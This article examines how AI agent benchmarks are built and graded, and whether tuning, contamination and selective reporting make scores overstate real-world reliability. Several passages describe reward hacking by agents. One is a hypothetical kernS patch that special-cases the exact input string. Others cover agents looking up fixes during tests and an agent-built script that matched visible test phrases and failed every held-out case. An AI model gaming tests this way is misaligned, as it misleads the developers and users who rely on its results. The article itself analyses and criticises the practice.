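# Tuning AI agents toward benchmarks, and whether scores outrun reliability in use

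## What does an agent benchmark measure, and what is it taken to predict?

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model, that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a terminal or a browser. An agent fixing a bug, for example, opens files, runs the program, reads the error, edits the code and runs it again, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Developers and buyers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of grading them. A benchmark usually yields one number, the share of tasks solved. Companies publish these scores when they release a model, and readers expect an agent with a higher score to be more useful at work. The argument over benchmark tuning is about whether scores still predict usefulness when developers build agents to score well on the benchmark.

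A model alone only produces text. An agent also has a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, prompts, memory and retries. SWE-Agent, a scaffold for programming work, provides a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time, an editing tool that checks for coding errors, and a command for searching a folder, as Brand and Denain explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025). Any test of an agent tests the model and the scaffold working together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says in its definitions, although people speak of "the model's score".

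### One task, from bug report to grade

The best-known benchmark for coding agents is *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). Its tasks come from GitHub, the site where programmers store code and discuss its faults. On GitHub, an "issue" is a bug report or feature request, and a "pull request" is a proposed change to the code, which the project's maintainers may merge. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each change, and kept the 2,294 cases in which the software installed and at least one test went from failing to passing.

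One task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function kernS, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code used a variable before giving it a value. The agent receives the text of this report and a copy of SymPy from before the fix, but not the fix that the maintainers merged or the tests that will determine its grade. It works inside its scaffold until it submits a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove.

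A grader then decides whether the task was solved. In SWE-bench, the grader is a program that restores the old version of SymPy, installs it, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's patch and runs all the tests. Some are "fail-to-pass" tests, which fail on the old code and pass on the maintainers' repair. For kernS, the most important one checks that the function returns 2x/(x−1) when given the string from the bug report. The others are "pass-to-pass", or regression, tests, which passed before the repair and must still pass, to ensure that the agent's patch hasn't broken other functions. A typical SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the benchmark score is the percentage of tasks solved.

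So the score measures something exact, and narrower than the ability to fix bugs. The grader doesn't assess clarity, so a clumsy repair that no maintainer would want earns the same credit as a good one. It can also fail a sensible repair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, in which a user reported that one setting had no effect. The hidden test passes only if the software issues a warning in the exact words that the maintainers agreed on in a discussion the agent can't see. To remove such tasks, OpenAI and the benchmark's creators had 93 software developers screen a large sample, and they published 500 tasks that passed the screening under the name SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI has since withdrawn that set as a measure of leading models.

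Scores also depend on the scaffold used to run the model, which makes them harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of SWE-bench Lite, an easier 300-task subset of SWE-bench, with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one.

Besides running tests, a benchmark can have a second model mark the work against a written rubric, or have people judge it. According to Anthropic, code-based graders are fast, cheap and reproducible but reject valid answers that don't match the expected pattern, while human graders are slow and expensive but come closest to what an expert user would think. Coding suits automatic grading because running a program shows whether it works. This has helped the SWE-bench format spread. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, traces successors that extend the format to other programming languages, issues with images,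 and longer and harder tasks.

### Training on graded tasks

Developers can use a grader to train a model as well as test it. In reinforcement learning, a developer has the model attempt a task many times, grades each attempt, and adjusts the model's internal weights to make the behavior in the better attempts more likely. If a model tries a bug repair sixteen times and passes the tests in four, training strengthens whatever it did in those four. The developer needs only a task and a way to check the result, not a worked solution. A simulated workplace with tasks and a grader, used in this way, is called an RL environment, and it has the same parts as a SWE-bench task: a codebase, a request and some tests. A developer who just wants a model to be good at repairing software will therefore build environments that look a lot like the benchmark, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the developer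 was targeting the benchmark.

Machine learning developers have traditionally fitted a model on training data, chosen between versions on validation data, and used test data only to report the final result. Jimenez and colleagues kept this separation when they trained their own model, taking 19,000 training examples from 37 projects that do not appear in the benchmark. Tuning prompts and scaffold settings calls for the same separation, even though it changes no weights. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to set aside two to five items for exploring, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for one final run. It calls the failure to separate these "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in the field.

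An engineer who tries forty prompts and keeps the one with the highest test score has fitted the prompt to that test a little, even without looking at an answer. This makes the score less accurate, an effect called adaptive overfitting. Held-out tasks avoid it because the developer neither trained on them nor consulted them while choosing. Outsiders can't be sure that a public benchmark score is free of it, because they can't see how many times the company checked its score during development.

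### Capability and reliability

"How good is this agent?" can mean whether it can ever do the task, or whether it does the task reliably and to the standard of the person who asked. Agents vary from run to run, so the two answers can differ widely.

Anthropic sets out two measures that pull them apart. If an agent solves a task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, written pass@k, is

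$$1-(1-p)^k,$$

and the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed, written pass^k, is

$$p^k.$$

If each attempt independently has a $p = 0.75$ chance of success, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds (pass@3) is about 98%, and the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) is about 42%. The first figure is closer to what a programmer who can discard bad drafts cares about, while the second matters more to a company whose agent handles refunds, because every customer gets a single attempt.

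An ordinary benchmark score doesn't show whether an agent succeeds on the same tasks every time. Two agents could each average 70% on a hundred tasks, one by solving the same seventy on every run and the other by having a 70% chance on each task. Over five runs, the first would have a pass^5 (the share of tasks solved every time) of 70%, and the second about 17%. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that this difference matters because users can learn to work around a fixed set of failures, but not failures that occur on different tasks each time.

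Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turn this into a formal measure. They run each task several times, note the share $p$ of runs that succeed, and compute $(2p-1)^2$. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The average over all tasks is the agent's outcome consistency. Given enough runs, the steady agent gets 1 and the erratic agent 0.16. An agent that failed every task every time would also get 1, because the measure is separate from capability. Consistency is one of four dimensions they borrow from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions change, such as when a tool times out or a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence tracks its actual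 success. Safety, in their narrow sense, is how often the agent breaks operating rules and how much harm follows.

Field reliability is how dependably an agent does acceptable work for its users across repeated runs and varied conditions. It covers most of the above and adds the user's own standard. For kernS, the user might want a repair that another programmer can understand next year, which no test in the task checks.

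Some readers of a benchmark score need to know whether an agent can ever do a task, while others need to know whether it will do the task reliably. OpenAI adopted SWE-bench to help track whether its models were approaching a dangerous degree of autonomy, and for that purpose the first question is close to the right one. Buyers need an answer to the second. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards institute NIST expects good evaluation to inform decisions about procuring and deploying AI, but grants that automated benchmarks cannot serve every purpose. Measurement specialists would say that buyers need a test with both construct validity, meaning that it measures the skill it is meant to measure, and external validity, meaning that its results carry over to real conditions.

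### Three claims that come bundled

Complaints about benchmark tuning usually contain three claims:

- Developers tune. They choose training data, environments, scaffolds or model versions because these raise a benchmark score.
- Scores overstate usefulness, or rise faster than it does.
- The tuning causes the overstatement.

Evidence for one is often presented as evidence for all of them, and it shouldn't be.

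A developer can tune a model toward a benchmark, by any definition of tuning, without the higher score overstating the model's ability. For example, a developer whose SWE-bench score trails a rival's might build ten thousand new bug-repair tasks from projects outside the benchmark and train its model on them. The model could then get better at tracing faults both in SymPy, which is part of the benchmark, and in a bank's private code.

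A benchmark score can overstate an agent's usefulness even if nobody tuned the agent toward the benchmark. By Brand and Denain's count, about 90% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take an experienced engineer under an hour, and nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django. The task descriptions are clear because screening removed the vague ones. A firm with vague requests and unfamiliar code will get less from the agent than the score suggests. The cause is distribution shift, a difference in kind or difficulty between the tasks tested and the tasks met later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review backed by many governments, states that automated tests in controlled settings often overestimate practical utility. Its example is an agent whose code worked but still needed a lot of human effort on documentation, formatting and quality.

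The overstatement claim also has a weaker and a stronger version. Suppose an agent's score goes from 40% to 60% over a year while the share of its users' tasks that it does acceptably goes from 20% to 40%. The score is 20 points too high throughout, but its rise matches the agent's progress. If the share of tasks done acceptably had reached only 30%, the score would have overstated the progress too. A buyer with some experience can correct for a constant gap, but a widening gap is much harder to allow for. If agents are being tuned toward benchmarks, we would expect the gap to widen.

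A developer may tune an agent toward a benchmark, and the score may overstate the agent's usefulness, without the first causing the second. If the whole gap between score and usefulness comes from missing documentation, then stopping the tuning might lower both together and leave the gap unchanged. Tuning causes the gap only to the extent that the gap would have been smaller without it. Tuning can also inflate a score that is accurate overall, for example if it adds five points and faulty tests wrongly subtract five. Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure loses its value once people make it a target, states the causal claim in general form but doesn't give the size of the effect in any particular case.

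### Tuning, contamination and reward hacking

Critics often use "gaming the benchmark" for three things that have different causes and different remedies. The kernS task can illustrate each.

Developers usually tune to a benchmark before the test, for example by training on other Python bug reports or picking the scaffold that scores best on SWE-bench. This doesn't have to involve the repair for kernS. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call the training part of this "training on the test task". They say it "is not a malpractice", but argue that it confounds comparisons between models, since one model may have had more practice at the kind of task on the test.

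Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's own tasks or answers in a model's training data. SymPy is public, so a developer collecting web text in bulk may unintentionally include the maintainers' repair of kernS, and the model might then reproduce it from memory. A developer can also tune heavily toward a benchmark while keeping all of its tasks out of the training data. The line between tuning and contamination is less clear than these definitions suggest. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes contamination by test items, which can reduce a test to memory, from a milder form in which the model has seen a benchmark's practice examples. A model that has seen three school maths problems of a certain type may have to reason through the fourth, but after ten thousand it may only need to apply a familiar pattern.

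*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking as cheating that inflates a score in a way that does not generalize. In the kernS task, the bug report contains the exact string on which the function crashes. An agent could pass the fail-to-pass check by adding a line that recognizes this string and returns the expected expression, leaving the fault in place for every other input that triggers it. Because the agent does the cheating, a developer can publish the inflated score without having had any part in it. The term "solution contamination" can be misleading. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, use it for an agent that looks up the answer during the test, for example by finding a newer version of the code online. Cutting off internet access would stop that lookup but would not affect a repair already in the model's training data.

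The three can contribute to one another. NIST warns that reinforcement learning can produce unintended solutions when the training tasks have loopholes, and that a model may behave the same way in evaluations. A developer who tunes a model on thousands of carelessly graded environments could therefore accidentally teach it reward hacking, even if the training data contains no benchmark tasks.

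## Why do developers aim at benchmark scores?

A company that releases an AI model has to persuade people who have never used it, and benchmark scores are the quickest way to do that. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced a new leading model in September 2026, gives three scores in its opening paragraph, including 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar computer games. Scores then appear in sales decks and executive briefings. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

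Judging a benchmark's methods takes time and expertise, so buyers rely on scores from famous leaderboards they recognize. Heiner (2026) makes this argument in *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* and admits to being in the same position with any benchmark he hasn't inspected in detail. Heiner works for Surge, which builds benchmarks, and puts the cost of a good one at $15 million for 1,000 coding tasks. Most buyers won't pay anything close to that, so they use the scores that developers publish.

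This gives developers a motive to raise their scores, but it doesn't show how they do it. They can improve the model in general, tune it toward the benchmark, or leave it unchanged and choose which results to publish. The last, selective reporting, is the easiest to study from outside because launch announcements are public.

### Which scores companies publish

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) studied 139 model releases from 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and four Chinese companies. They wanted to see how companies present models to the public, so they read press releases and company blogs and left out research papers and model cards (technical documents about a model's abilities and risks). They recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned in the announcements, merged variants of the same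 test, and sorted the benchmarks into 22 categories by what their creators claim they measure. One author did the sorting and the others reviewed it, so the categories are less reliable than the counts.

The announcements mentioned 231 benchmarks, of which 146 appeared in the announcements of only one developer and 89 in only one release. AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, was the most popular, but it appeared in fewer than half of the releases. SWE-bench Verified ranked seventh overall and fourth among closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Developers also disagreed about what the tests measure. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a coding test, but developers presented it as one in only 53.7% of the releases that used it. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" between releases.

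About 72% of the benchmarks in use were no more than three years old, which suggests quick turnover, though one year of data can't show how long a developer stays with a benchmark. Known faults don't seem to drive the turnover. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular test of expert knowledge, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of that test's mentions in the dataset came after the report. Developers also increasingly cite tests they helped create. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer wholly or partly created and used on its own models.

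The researchers conclude that benchmarks in launch announcements work mainly as "flexible narrative devices", which goes somewhat further than their counts support. Developers of audio models and coding models ought to cite different tests, and the researchers had no access to scores that companies calculated but left out. The counts do establish that companies have a wide choice of what to report, and that readers can seldom compare two launches directly. Companies also choose which rival models to include. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026, it compared the model with Google's latest and with older models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but didn't say how it compared with those two companies' newest models, according to Fortune (2026).

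### Twenty-seven versions before Llama 4

Evidence that a company withheld some of its test results is harder to find. The best documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. It tests chat rather than agents, but the incentives are the same. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by the site's rankings. The operators convert the votes into chess-style ratings, where a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

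In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that developers could enter several unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena under aliases, see how each scored, and publish only the result for the version they released. By sampling the site's contests from January to March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs.

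Keeping the best of many ratings inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because every rating is partly luck and the highest probably reflects good luck. Singh and colleagues showed this on the live site by entering two identical copies of a model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097.

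Meta's gain is unknown because the scores of its 27 versions are private. Singh and colleagues estimated the general effect with a simulation, but they report it inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in their summary of findings and about 50 points for twenty in their detailed account. Arena, which runs the site, replied that the researchers arbitrarily chose the width of the bell curve from which the simulation draws scores, and that this width determines the result. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrive. An 11-point gain means winning 51.6% of contests instead of half.

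Arena probably has the better argument about the size of the luck effect, but its answer to the experiment with identical copies is weaker. Arena correctly points out that the two ratings have overlapping margins of error, but a developer who can discard the lower rating benefits from that error until enough new votes come in. Arena partly conceded this by promising to mark a score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes if the developer tested more than ten versions in parallel. It denies favoring anyone, and says that its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may enter as many versions as capacity allows. But it also confirms that it publishes results only for publicly available models, which makes selective reporting possible.

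If the versions differ in quality, new votes won't remove the winner's advantage. Arena considers this a benefit, because testing helps developers find their best model. Whether other users benefit depends on whether they want what Arena's voters want. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data, then compared each with a Meta model of similar size on 500 prompts from the site. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%, while scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, fell slightly. Arena objects that an AI model picked the winners instead of human voters. A knowledge exam is also a poor test of whether a chatbot has become more helpful. The experiment therefore shows that training on Arena data improves results on similar prompts, but not whether it makes the model more helpful in general. Both sides have a stake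 in the dispute, since many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena.

There is firmer evidence of tuning for Llama 4. Arena wrote in April 2025 that Meta's entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the version that the public could download, which was a different model from the one that earned the original score.

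### Four launches in one week

Agent benchmarks leave developers more room for choice than chat rankings, since developers also pick the scaffold. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released models in the first days of September 2026, and Marie (2026) compared their benchmark tables in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*. On DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 67.4%. Taken at face value, these scores make Meta's model the best coding agent of the four, with Anthropic's well behind.

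DeepSWE has 113 tasks, so Meta's lead over OpenAI comes to less than two tasks, and chance alone could move any of these scores by about four percentage points. No one tested the four models together under the same conditions, either. According to Tenten, a digital agency, Meta ran its own model at the highest reasoning setting and took its rivals' scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Marie doesn't object to reusing published scores, but objects that it can favor the new model, which gets a fresh run with the newest scaffold and the most generous settings, while its rivals may appear with older or lower-effort results.

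The tables also give different scores for the same model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9% on AutomationBench, a test of office software tasks, in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scored 75.4% in Anthropic's table and 68.3% in Meta's. Because Meta's table gives its rival a higher score on one test and a lower score on the other, incompatible test setups seem a likelier explanation than deliberate distortion. Incompatible setups might also help explain Fable 5.1's low DeepSWE score. The public leaderboard had Opus 5, a July model, at 74%, well above the newer Fable 5.1, but the two tied for first place at 92% in a small test by Ruby on Rails (2026), the web framework project.

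Meta's 75.4% came from a "max reasoning" configuration that the company was still holding back for safety testing, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding*. The independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Meta's widely available version 61 on its general index, against 66 for Fable 5.1. Meta's first place therefore depended on the test and the configuration. The general index is also built from benchmarks, so it doesn't measure which model is more reliable at work.

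### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 shows more clearly how much the configuration matters, because its operator, ARC Prize, publishes results for more than one. The agent plays a simple game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's standard scaffold is the same for every developer and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. A second scaffold uses features that the developer designed for its own models. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long.

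| Model | Standard scaffold | With OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The GPT-6 figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI ran the 38.3% test itself. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's 70.3% for the same model in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

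Comparing scores from different columns can be badly misleading. ARC Prize's own results page lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% one above the other, which looks like a gain of 92 points in under two months. On roughly matching setups, the gain was about 55 points with the standard scaffold, or 62 with OpenAI's features. Either is still a huge improvement. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, therefore overstates the role of the scaffold (also called a harness), since GPT-5.6 scored only 38.3% with similar features.

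The higher score is legitimate, too. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, objects to scaffolds custom-made for the benchmark but accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use, provided that the settings and costs are clearly reported. A buyer who will use OpenAI's features learns more from the 100%, while someone comparing models under equal conditions needs the 70.3%. Neither number shows how well the agent will work in an office. ARC Prize cautions that its games, which have fixed rules and goals, don't represent the open-ended real world. A perfect score is therefore compatible with the user complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra in TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

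### The case for having a target

Developers would need measurable targets even if nobody else saw the results, because they have to choose between versions of a model throughout its development and can't have people judge every one. Even *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems with AI benchmarking, acknowledges that benchmarks give developers frequent, relatively cheap feedback and help them find weaknesses.

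A public test can expose a real fault, as when GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The setup discarded the model's reasoning after every move, and a customer who built an agent the same way would presumably have had the same trouble. Heiner, a critic of tuning toward benchmarks, also accepts that it may at first improve both the score and people's opinion of the model. He says the two diverge only when developers push further, but he offers an illustration of this and no measurements.

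Another defense is that the leading closed developers check their public scores against private evaluations, and so would notice if a model had improved only on the public test. There is good evidence that private evaluations exist. Ganhotra describes an internal Anthropic test of autonomous coding and OpenAI's "Expert-SWE (Internal)", on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 68.5%. There is also some evidence that both companies examine their public scores, since they have added footnotes to coding results warning that models may have memorized some of the problems.

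There is much less evidence that private results restrain what companies publish. OpenAI and Anthropic released those internal scores only for their own models, and OpenAI disclosed nothing about what its test contains or how it vetted the tasks. Customers also run private tests. The makers of the coding agent Devin praised GPT-6 Astra's results on theirs, but the praise appeared on OpenAI's launch page, where OpenAI chose whom to quote. Outsiders can't tell whether a disappointing private result has ever led a developer to withhold a high public score, which is partly why Ganhotra wants internal benchmarks to have the same audit trail as public ones.

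## How does a benchmark shape training and scaffolds, and do the gains carry over?

Developers can raise an agent's benchmark score by building RL environments that resemble the benchmark, fine-tuning the model on successful attempts, keeping the highest-scoring version of the model, or rewriting the prompts and scaffold until the score goes up. Any of these methods can also make the agent better at other work. Researchers test this by tuning an agent on some tasks and grading it on different ones.

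### Four ways to raise a score

The method used to build SWE-bench can also produce training tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes an automated version that applies similar filters and the same before-and-after tests to 450,000 GitHub pull requests, with a language model writing the installation instructions. This yields about 21,000 tasks. Other pipelines plant new bugs in working code and keep each bug that breaks an existing test, so a single codebase can supply many tasks. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. Kourabi and Patel infer that the leading labs combine tasks from pull requests with tasks from planted bugs.

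Developers can also use the same tasks to fine-tune a model on successful attempts. They save the full record of an attempt that passed, including every command the model ran, and train the model to reproduce it. Fine-tuning can work with a single good attempt, while reinforcement learning needs several attempts with different grades so that it can favor the better ones.

Training also produces a series of saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, whose scores differ. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with the best SWE-bench score lets the benchmark influence the model without training on it. Part of that checkpoint's lead is usually luck, as with the private versions on Chatbot Arena.

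Prompts and scaffolds are easier to change than weights, and an AI model can now rewrite them. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a coding agent reads the code, logs and scores of earlier scaffolds, writes a new one, tests it, and repeats. The paper tests the method on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a terminal, and uses the same tasks to search for a scaffold and to compute its final score. It calls this "standard practice", since other developers have published accounts of doing the same, and argues that the benchmark is too small and expensive to split. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the new scaffold solved 76.4% of the tasks, against 74.7% for one that engineers had written by hand. That is a lead of one or two tasks, and without held-out tasks we can't tell whether any of it would carry over to other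 tasks.

Searching for a better scaffold sometimes yields no improvement. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) reports ten rounds of scaffold search with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The original scaffold solved 70.8% of the tasks, the best new one matched it, and the other nine did worse. The researchers attribute this to stronger models needing less help from a scaffold. That may be true on Terminal-Bench, but it isn't a general rule, because GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a change of scaffold.

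### What AI labs buy

Much of the evidence about how labs use RL environments comes from interviews. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for the research organization Epoch AI, nine on calls and nine in writing. The interviewees came from environment startups, frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable models) and newer AI developers.

The labs buy environments and the tasks that go with them. A lab might buy a codebase with a failing test, a copy of Airbnb's website where the agent has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, or a copy of Excel where it has to build a pivot table. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000, and a lab pays four or five times the normal price for exclusive rights. Barber and Denain also cite a report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed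 spending over $1 billion on environments in a year.

Labs mostly use these products for reinforcement learning. An employee of one startup estimated that requests for training environments outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to 1. Labs also fine-tune on the successful attempts. One founder said this appeals especially to labs that are behind, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. Sellers often don't know which use a customer intends.

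Interviewees complained most often about reward hacking, such as a model looking up the repair in a later version of the codebase. One founder said it takes many rounds of checking to close such loopholes. Quality is also hard to maintain as production grows. One lab researcher complained of buggy website copies that are useless for training, and another worried that contractors were handing their work to language models. Tasks also need to be the right difficulty. If the model always passes a task or always fails it, there is no better attempt to reinforce, so several interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2–3% of the time. A developer might drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

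The interviews contain signs that benchmarks influence which environments get built. Prime Intellect, which runs an open exchange for environments, has offered bounties for ones based on prominent benchmarks. One researcher thought that the best task makers are probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used". But other answers point to paid work as the influence. A founder had seen coding environments move away from the simple SWE-bench format toward a realistic workplace with an issue tracker and a code editor. Demand was also growing for office tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, which another founder attributed to labs wanting tasks that are both valuable and quantifiable. Many of the interviewees sell environments, so they have reason to describe their products as realistic. The interviews are good evidence of which environments are bought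 and sold, but they can't show whether those environments make agents more reliable.

### Sutskever's hypothesis

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, linked environments to models' disappointing results in use. He was puzzled that models did so well on hard evaluations while their economic impact lagged far behind. He gave the example of a coding model that fixes one bug but introduces a second, then fixes the second but brings back the first.

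Sutskever offered two explanations for the gap between benchmark scores and performance in use. One is that reinforcement learning makes models too narrowly focused. The other is that developers, who once trained on all the text they could get, now have to decide which reinforcement learning environments to build. They want good scores on release day, so they "take inspiration from the evals", perhaps without meaning to. He added that this would explain the gap if models also generalize poorly from what they practice. The hypothesis depends on poor generalization, because if practice on benchmark-like tasks improved a model equally at everything else, choosing those tasks wouldn't create a gap.

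Sutskever was giving testimony and measured neither part of it. He introduced his account of the environment teams with "From what I hear", and he had left OpenAI the year before. A month later, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote more bluntly in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that lab teams "inevitably" build environments close to the benchmarks, and that "Training on the test set is a new art form". Similar accounts from two well-connected researchers make it more likely that the practice is common, but neither researcher named a lab or a benchmark, or estimated how many points the practice adds.

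Sutskever also compared models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and contrasted that student with one who does nearly as well after 100. He and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. But the second student presumably began with more talent, and nothing in the story suggests that practice made the first one worse. The analogy supports Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' warning about comparing models with different amounts of practice, but it doesn't show that the practice was wasted.

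### Twelve tuned tasks, then ten new ones

In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested the second part of the hypothesis, poor generalization, on scaffolds. They gave three automated methods 200 attempts each to improve the same agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, using 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. They then tested the tuned agents on ten other hard tasks that had not been used for tuning.

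The first method, GEPA, rewrites the agent's prompt after reflecting on what went wrong. Meta Harness, the method of Lee and colleagues, edits the scaffold's code. RELAI-VCL can edit either, and rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do. The researchers' own company, RELAI, makes it. Each agent tried every task twice, and the paper's percentages work out to these numbers of successes:

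| Agent | 12 tuned tasks (24 attempts) | 10 new tasks (20 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 15 | 10 |
| GEPA | 17 | 7 |
| Meta Harness | 16 | 14 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 13 |

All three methods improved the agent on the tasks used for tuning. On the new tasks, agents tuned by the two methods that could edit code did better than the untuned agent, while the agent tuned by GEPA did worse. The new tasks' longer time limits and possibly greater difficulty wouldn't explain the difference, because the untuned agent ran on the same tasks.

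These samples are tiny, and chance could easily produce a gap of three successes in 20 attempts. The edits are better evidence of whether the gains carry over. GEPA's prompt grew from five lines to 103, mostly lessons filed under the names of individual tasks, with details apparently copied from them. Meta Harness made the agent better at noticing when a command had finished and at handling badly formed tool calls, which should help with almost any terminal task. The researchers rank their own method first for transfer, but that ranking covers all 22 tasks, including the 12 used to tune it. On the new tasks alone, Meta Harness had one more success than their method.

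The researchers then gave each method 200 more attempts, this time on all 22 tasks. GEPA rose from 24 to 32 successes in 44 attempts, and RELAI-VCL rose from 32 to 34. Meta Harness fell from 30 to 26, even though its first round of edits had carried over well.

### Agents that build agents

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, found a much larger gap when they asked coding agents to build other agents. In ten of their 25 tasks, the coding agent starts with an empty folder and a written requirement, such as one for an agent that translates scientific papers and displays the translations beside the originals. It can test its work on two visible cases and revise it up to ten times. The researchers then freeze the agent it built and run that agent on six held-out cases.

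Five builder models tried each of the ten tasks. In 11 of the 50 runs, the finished agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases, but these agents averaged only 9.9 on the held-out cases. The held-out average across all 50 runs was 11.2, so a near-perfect visible score did not indicate a better agent. One of the 11, built by the small model Qwen3.6 to analyze databases, was a 2,073-line script that looked for phrases from the two visible cases and ran queries written for them. It failed all six held-out cases, five of them within a hundredth of a second.

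The drop from 90 to 9.9 overstates overfitting in the usual sense, because the held-out cases also check parts of the requirement that the visible cases leave out. One visible translation case asks for Chinese, for instance, while a held-out case asks for Japanese and has a paragraph that runs across two pages. An agent can fail such a case because the builder never finished the feature, not because the builder fitted the agent to the visible cases. A customer would still be right to complain, since the builder had the full requirement in writing.

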